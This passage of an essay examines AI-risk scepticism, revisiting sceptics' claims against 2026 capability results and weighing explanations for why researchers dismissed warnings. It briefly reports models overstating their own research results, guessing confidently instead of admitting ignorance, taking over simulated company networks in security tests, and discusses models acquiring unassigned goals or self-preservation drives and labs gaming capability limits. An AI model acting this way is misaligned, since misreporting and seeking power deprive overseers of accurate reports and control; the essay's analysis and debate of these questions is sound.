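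More seriously, this objection is incompatible with the argument from narrowness. For years sceptics had said that the danger would come from general AI and that existing systems were not general AI. If the term has no clear meaning, neither does the second claim. Mueller's argument is therefore a reason to drop the distinction and ask what particular systems can do. The European rules on systemic risk already work roughly like that, and so does a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. Neither requires a definition of general intelligence, and a model that could break into a network would be alarming whether or not it counted as general.

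### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most substantial newer case against alarm. They also reject the division between narrow and general, and replace it with a ladder of generality. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* summarises the version in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. The first computing machines did one job each. General-purpose computers removed the need to build a new machine for every job, machine learning removed the need to write a new program, and language models removed the need to collect new data, because the user can describe the task. Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI a serious long-term possibility, but wrote in 2024 that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet" and that nobody knew how many rungs were left.

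In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades, because organisations had to learn how to use them. They give several reasons to expect the same again:

- Much valuable knowledge is not written down. A machine would have to get it from slow and costly dealings with the world, as self-driving cars did.
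- Programmers have been automating their own work since the first compilers, so AI that helps to build AI continues an old trend and need not cause an explosion.
- People owe their power to technology more than to their brains. A machine that turned on them would face people who had AI too.
- Defenders can use whatever attackers use. Software companies, for example, search their own products for flaws with the same tools as hackers.

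They therefore want governments to focus less on limiting the models and more on protecting particular targets, for example by regulating laboratories that can make viruses or disconnecting power stations from the internet.

This argument is much better than the one from narrowness, because it can still hold as models become more capable. It depends instead on whether institutions adapt in time. Its weakest part is the analogy with past automation. A compiler only translates a program that a person has designed. If AI also takes over the design, we can learn little from the history of compilers about what happens next. The claim about defenders also assumes that they act as quickly as attackers, and a hospital with old computers and two technicians may not.

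### The four claims at the end of 2026

The argument that Bundy and his fellow sceptics made in 2017 depended on four claims: that AI was narrow, that only general AI could cause a catastrophe, that narrow successes would not lead to general AI for decades, and that such a distant danger did not need attention yet.

Nobody can now defend the claim that AI systems are narrow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann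 Hypothesis*, November 2026). Another version of Claude, Claude Mythos Preview, had already worked with one researcher for 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a new American digital signature standard (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic, July 2026). The same model could also break into computers. In April 2026 it was the first to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by Britain's AI Security Institute (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AI Security Institute, December 2026).

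Ordinary paid work is in some ways a better test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI systems on real freelance projects, including design, video and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic published its own results in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21 per cent. Neither system was built separately for each kind of project, and Watson could not have done any of them.

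By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three in five projects, so it is not a general AI in the sense of a system that can do the full range of what people do. Models also give wrong answers with confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting it did not know. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put the figure at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

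Bundy had forecast that AI's areas of weakness would shrink but not vanish, and so far he has been right. He had also asked designers to give every system a model of its own limits. Artificial Analysis's guessing rate comes close to measuring this, and the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that some developers have worked harder on it than others, or have made different tradeoffs. But weaknesses are less reassuring than they were in 2017, because a machine that misremembers dates can still find a flaw in a signature scheme.

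His example of missile defence had already shown that a machine without general ability could cause a catastrophe. Foundation models could cause one in another way. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that if many critical systems rely on one model, a single defect could make them all fail at once, including the systems meant to catch the others' mistakes. A widely used general-purpose model can fail at thousands of jobs on the same day, whereas sceptics used to say that a narrow machine could fail only at its own job.

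Wide ability disproves the claim that all AI is narrow, but it does not by itself establish that AI will cause a catastrophe. That would require showing that a model could do enormous harm against people who resist, and that it would try to or that someone would make it. The evidence on the first point is mixed. In tests reported in December, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. But nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake had given them extra access. The HAWK case favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since the weakness was found before anyone had deployed the scheme. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026).

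What a model would try to do is harder to test. LeCun and Anthony Zador had assumed in 2019 that machines would serve whatever goals people gave them. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a language model might come to behave as if it had goals that nobody gave it, because it learns to predict text in which people persuade and deceive one another. They raised this as a problem for researchers to study, and a model that has learned to persuade is still far from one that tries to gain power. But the possibility means that developers have to make their models obedient and check that they are.

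The sceptics' third claim was half right. Deep Blue, Boss and Watson did not lead to general ability, and Bundy's doubts about joining such machines together were sound. General ability came from training single networks on a vast range of material, which he had barely considered, and the first clear example appeared three years after his article. Most forecasters continued to underestimate the pace of progress after that. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts covering 18 months and found that company leaders were the ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would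 score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, about a third of what they had reached by September.

These forecasts covered test scores and sales over a year and a half, and they are not direct evidence about extinction. The revenue is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption would be slow, though a company can buy a technology long before it reorganises its work around it. Models have done less well at AI research, where progress matters a great deal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results.

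The remaining claim, that the danger can wait, always depended on the danger being remote. Some of the people building the systems no longer talk as if it is remote. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

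Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in twenty, its perplexity is 20, as though it were choosing at random among twenty words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for this same skill, and the measure is attractive because it is a single number that anyone with the model can compute. Bundy had objected in 2017 to placing every mind on a single scale. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised a similar objection on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks and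 its ability to predict text need not improve. A laboratory could then stay within the agreed limit while its models kept getting better at breaking into networks.

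## Professional interest or technical judgement: explaining the dismissals

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about the danger of AI within months of ChatGPT's release, while Yann LeCun, who saw the same systems, continued to call the warnings ridiculous. Both were among the world's leading experts on neural networks, so technical knowledge alone can't explain who dismissed the warnings.

Scholars and participants in the dispute have offered five main explanations. Each should leave different traces.

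| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sound judgement on the evidence of the time | Researchers give reasons that others can check, and change their minds when the machines change |
| Memory of the AI winters | Older researchers are more dismissive, and dislike optimistic hype just as much |
| Defence of funding and autonomy | Researchers are more dismissive in front of funders and regulators than in private |
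| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Researchers become more worried once they learn the arguments |
| Irritation with celebrities | Dismissals begin when the celebrities speak, and the same argument does better coming from a colleague |

More than one explanation for the dismissals can be true, even for the same person. A researcher may have a good argument that general AI is far off and also find that argument convenient when a journalist asks about killer robots.

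### Famous outsiders

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) describes the warnings from 2014 to 2018 as a series of statements by "expanding experts", prestigious people whose knowledge of AI was questionable. Galanos argues that these statements shaped the view of AI as an existential threat and influenced policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, while AI experts were largely absent. Galanos recommends that governments include AI experts.

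According to Galanos's later thesis, proposals in 2016 for regulating AI and robots often cited Hawking. The citations show that the drafters had heard of him, but not that he influenced them. The White House council mentioned the fears but concluded that they should have little impact on current policy. The European Commission's expert group could agree only on a short paragraph and a footnote. The celebrities put the subject on the agenda, but they got little of what they might have wanted from these two documents.

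AI experts were also more involved than Galanos suggests. Two of their professional societies wrote to the White House, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the first prominent warning of 2014. The newspaper that published it put Hawking's name in the headline, so experts may seem absent partly because editors featured the author readers would recognise. Even Karanam, whose team argues that most researchers have other worries, writes that computer scientists were among the first to warn of the danger.

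Some experts were openly irritated by such warnings. In 2018 Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, warned in The Atlantic that human society was unprepared for AI. Galanos reports that Oren Etzioni responded by asking whether Dr Kissinger would like to hear his thoughts about the Vietnam War, and that LeCun said people used to holding power worried about robots taking over because "it's their job to 'take over'". Neither remark addressed what Kissinger had written. But LeCun also suggested that serious scientists had left speculation about the future to people like Kissinger in order to protect their own credibility.

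Irritation with celebrities cannot have started the dismissals, though. The AAAI panel published its sceptical report in 2009, and Pat Hayes called the whole idea ludicrous, before Musk or Hawking had said anything prominent about it. Messengers more respected within the field made no obvious difference either. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton spoke out in the first half of 2023, but support for giving safety research a higher priority barely rose between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and autumn 2023. However, a few months is a short time to change a profession's mind, and the two surveys covered different conferences. A cleaner test would be to give researchers the same argument, telling half that it came from Musk and half that it came from a colleague.

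### Winters and grant applications

For the thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists, mostly between 2017 and 2019, and gave them comic pseudonyms. Nineteen belonged to one centre run by two British universities, and most of the others came through referrals.

The researchers disagreed about what AI was, and several declined to define it. "Dalia Virtualia", a senior researcher in robotics and virtual reality, called intelligence a social label that changes over time, noting that five hundred years ago anyone who could do long division belonged to an elite. She also doubted that people who talked about superintelligence knew what they meant. A specialist in computer vision could define her own subject but said of AI, "honestly, I don't really know how to define it". A designer of robotic pets remembered forty European roboticists spending half an hour discussing the meaning of "sentience".

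People who think this way have an honest reason to distrust a warning about "AI" in general. But the professional societies had told the White House what most AI experts believed about superintelligence, and these interviews suggest that many of those experts would have disputed the term before giving an opinion.

The interviewees complained that the public hoped for or feared more than they could deliver, but many also admitted to exaggerating to win money. Virtualia described a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. Colleagues told him not to promise that it would recognise speech, because the software did not work on children's voices, but the reviewers in an internal funding competition refused to let him through unless he promised it. Another interviewee, who applied machine learning to construction, said that reviewers now rejected proposals for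 "traditional machine learning" because the applicant hadn't called it AI. By contrast, a veteran of the Alvey programme, a British government scheme that spent heavily on computing research in the 1980s, recalled that "we weren't allowed to call it AI".

This is good evidence that researchers describe their work to suit their funders. It is weaker evidence that they dismissed warnings for the same reason, because funders in these years usually wanted bigger promises. Someone afraid of another AI winter would have reason to avoid big promises as well as alarming predictions.

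LeCun did object to both. In 2015 he told IEEE Spectrum that he disliked hearing that deep learning "works just like the brain", because such claims raised expectations that could end in another winter. This is what we would expect if memories of the AI winters explain the dismissals. Others remembered the winters as milder. One interviewee took a master's degree in AI in the middle of the second winter and noticed nothing unusual. Another, who was in Edinburgh while James Lighthill was preparing his report, thought people exaggerated the report's effect and blamed some of the damage on rivalry between the university's AI departments.

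Personal memory also can't explain the younger sceptics. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey, the most experienced group was academics, with a median of about five years' professional experience in machine learning. Most respondents had therefore started work long after both winters, yet 42 per cent agreed that general AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. They could have picked up the attitude from their teachers as a tradition.

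Galanos acknowledges that the sample is mostly British academics, with four women and few people from the companies where many of the grandest expectations arose. Three interviewees had lived through the first British AI winter and seven recalled the second, but the chapter on promises mainly quotes people with at least twenty years in the field, so readers cannot compare the generations. The interviews were about definitions, promises and funding, so they show how researchers manage expectations but give only indirect evidence of why any of them rejected Nick Bostrom's argument.

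### Insiders who blamed the profession

Russell suspected tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI. His main evidence was how bad some of the arguments were. He had read or heard well-known researchers say that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Others said that machines had never killed millions of people and so never would, or that intelligence cannot be infinite and so concern about superintelligence was overblown.

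These are poor arguments, but Russell doesn't say who made them, so readers can't judge how typical they were. They also don't prove tribalism, since a clever person who is asked after a conference talk about a subject they have never thought about may say something just as silly.

Russell explained the dismissals as researchers defending AI, but he found it odd that they would defend it by saying it would never achieve its goals. David Krueger's account in *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, April 2023) may explain why they did. By 2012, he writes, several rounds of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks, such as autonomous driving. Researchers with these narrower ambitions could declare superhuman robots impossible without giving up their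 own goals.

Krueger had known the arguments about power-seeking machines before 2012, but assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". He thought his colleagues had been too quick to call outsiders ignorant and, in his experience, often didn't know the arguments about power-seeking. He had no survey to support this, but one of Galanos's interviewees, a professor with more than forty years in intelligent robotics, had said something similar a few years earlier. The professor took down books from the late 1970s and early 1980s, said they had asked big questions about where AI was going, and complained that many younger researchers "don't even know those questions exist". He meant philosophical questions about AI in general and wasn't warning of a catastrophe, so he had less reason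 than Krueger to want the complaint to be true.

Narrowing one's ambitions can also be a sensible response to failure, and the general programs of the 1960s had failed while specialised ones had worked. Krueger and a defender of the profession could therefore agree about everything that happened before 2012 and disagree only about whether researchers should have reconsidered general AI once deep learning began to succeed. According to Bart Selman, a good fraction of them had done so by about 2014.

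Krueger adds that the concern is easy to dismiss because no safe experiment can establish whether an AI system would kill everyone. Field cites a similar contrast by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between engineers, who start from problems in existing systems, and people with a more philosophical approach, who reason about very advanced systems without knowing many details. A researcher trained to trust experiments may reject a thought experiment about paperclips even with no professional interest to protect. This explanation for the dismissals is as plausible as tribalism.

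### What the survey of familiarity can show

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. He was an ERA fellow himself, and ERA paid for the work. To find out what sceptics think, he had a language model extract the main objections from 42 interviews with AI experts conducted by Vael Gates. He turned these objections into nine statements for respondents to rate.

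The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. These clusters are tendencies, and many people held views from both. Although 43 per cent thought the risks were overstated, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

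Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. His results show that 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though his abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

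Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But people who are already concerned may also choose to read more of the research, and something else, such as having friends who work on AI safety, may make people both more concerned and more familiar with it.

A small group of safety researchers may account for the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of respondents, no more than about ten people. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks were overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among the academics. If they also knew the term better than everyone else by two standard deviations, they alone would produce a correlation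 of about −0.24, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the remaining 91 per cent. Publishing the correlation without the safety researchers would help to show whether they account for it.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means, though most of them did not know the phrase.

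Field did run a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages and then rated the statements again. The passages included Russell's summary of the problem, a vivid scenario of the near future and, for comparison, a news story that did not mention general AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage should have made respondents less sceptical. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past it, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A fairer trial would give a semester's course to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers.

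The most worried respondents knew slightly less about technical machine learning than the others did. A sceptic could therefore attribute their fear to unfamiliarity with machine learning, just as one might attribute scepticism to unfamiliarity with safety research. This evidence doesn't justify either inference.

Some of the written comments are easier to interpret because the respondents gave their reasons, though they may have been wrong. One complained that a passage "extrapolate[s] naively from a graph". Another wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own.

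### Comparisons with tobacco and climate change

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) distinguishes scepticism that aims to understand a subject from scepticism that serves some other purpose. His example of the second kind is the tobacco industry, which, to avoid regulation, promoted the idea from the 1950s that the link between smoking and cancer was unresolved. He found nothing on that scale in AI, where sceptics had bought no advertising campaigns and rarely attacked individual scholars.

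Baum did see hints of political motives in academics protecting their field's reputation, in Steven Pinker protecting a story about human progress, and in executives such as Mark Zuckerberg who had reason to fear regulation. He offers little direct evidence of motive, and says so in Pinker's case. Some of his facts weigh against a political explanation. AI researchers in 2018 could easily find jobs, so they had less to defend than in the 1970s. In his survey of 45 projects to build general AI, he found only two that dismissed the risks. If a stake in AI reliably led people to dismiss the risks, he should have found many more.

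Documents would be better evidence. As Baum notes, ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. A similar gap between what an AI company's staff believed about catastrophic risk and what the company told the public would show that its scepticism was political, but Baum reports none.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares sceptics to people who deny climate change, and defines "AI risk denial" as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. It sorts the sceptics into types, including the "wrong experts", who know AI but not AI safety. Yampolskiy likens them to experts on cement, who need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and, according to Field, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent.

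Yampolskiy assumes what he needs to prove when he makes the comparison with climate science. Climate scientists reached their consensus through measurement, and one who found less warming than expected would still be a climate scientist. People often go into AI safety because they already think the danger is real, so their agreement about it is to be expected. The consensus he describes is also that safety deserves resources, which is a much weaker claim than that superintelligence will probably be catastrophic. Yampolskiy partly concedes the problem when he says that "skepticism" is a fairer word than "denial" for doubts about future systems, because nobody can test those systems yet.

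Yampolskiy's paper does contain one useful piece of evidence about motives. After a paper on how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI was published, senior researchers contacted its authors, worried about the effect on AI's development and funding. He does not say who they were or how many there were. But they objected that the paper might harm the field, which is different from saying it was mistaken.

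### The same questions for the people who warned

People who warn of catastrophe also have careers and donors. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy man with a strong interest in the far future, as a co-founder of the most prominent centres for studying AI safety. It quotes the historian David Brock, who calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. Galanos notes that Bostrom founded one institute that studies the implications of AI and had a formal role at three others. Readers may mistake similar warnings from institutes with overlapping boards and donors for independent opinions.

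This gives outsiders a reason to check the work, and some have found faults in it. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, argues that the field relies on assumptions that are hard to justify and that lead it away from best practice in disaster reduction and climate science. It also warns that researchers preoccupied with extinction may recommend measures that do more harm than good. This is a better criticism than Brock's, because researchers can respond by stating and testing their assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* similarly asks the community to publish its research materials so that outsiders can challenge its claims.

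The worried camp has been as flexible about credentials as its opponents. Etzioni accused Musk and Hawking of fearing what they did not understand. Russell replied that Hawking was familiar with scientific reasoning and that Musk had supervised and invested in many AI projects. By that standard, Zuckerberg was qualified too. Yampolskiy wants people to discount commentators with no formal training in AI safety, and lists psychologists and web developers among them. Under his rule, people would discount Pinker, but also Musk, Hawking and most of the AI researchers who have signed open letters about the danger.

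*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the complaint that many safety researchers don't write code by pointing out that nobody has to work in a laboratory to understand the dangers of a pandemic from a biological weapon. That is true of the pandemic's consequences, but whether anyone can make a given virus is a question for people who work in laboratories. Much of the dispute over AI was similarly about what people could build, and when.

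### Where boundary-work explains the record

Boundary-work explains the dismissals better than technical disagreement does when people change their standard of expertise to suit their conclusion. If AI researchers had only disagreed with Hawking's argument, they would not have needed to mention that he was a physicist. If they thought his field mattered, they should have objected equally to Pinker, a psychologist who shared their view, but that objection came mostly from Musk's supporters. Disagreement about machines does not predict that each side would question mainly its opponents' credentials.

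There was a gap between what professional bodies said and what their members thought. An official who read only the AAAI committee's 2016 submission would not have guessed how many researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The committee may have been protecting the field, or it may have misjudged its colleagues' views, as specialists in language processing later did when they guessed one another's opinions.

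The concept explains much less about why particular people did or didn't change their minds. Bengio knew Russell's argument and wasn't hostile to the people who made it. He put the problem aside because of an estimate about machines, and he took it up when new machines led him to revise that estimate.

The same is true of the better technical arguments. Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin may have wanted to protect their discipline when they called the need for labelled data an obstacle, but researchers had to experiment with unlabelled text to find out whether they could overcome it.
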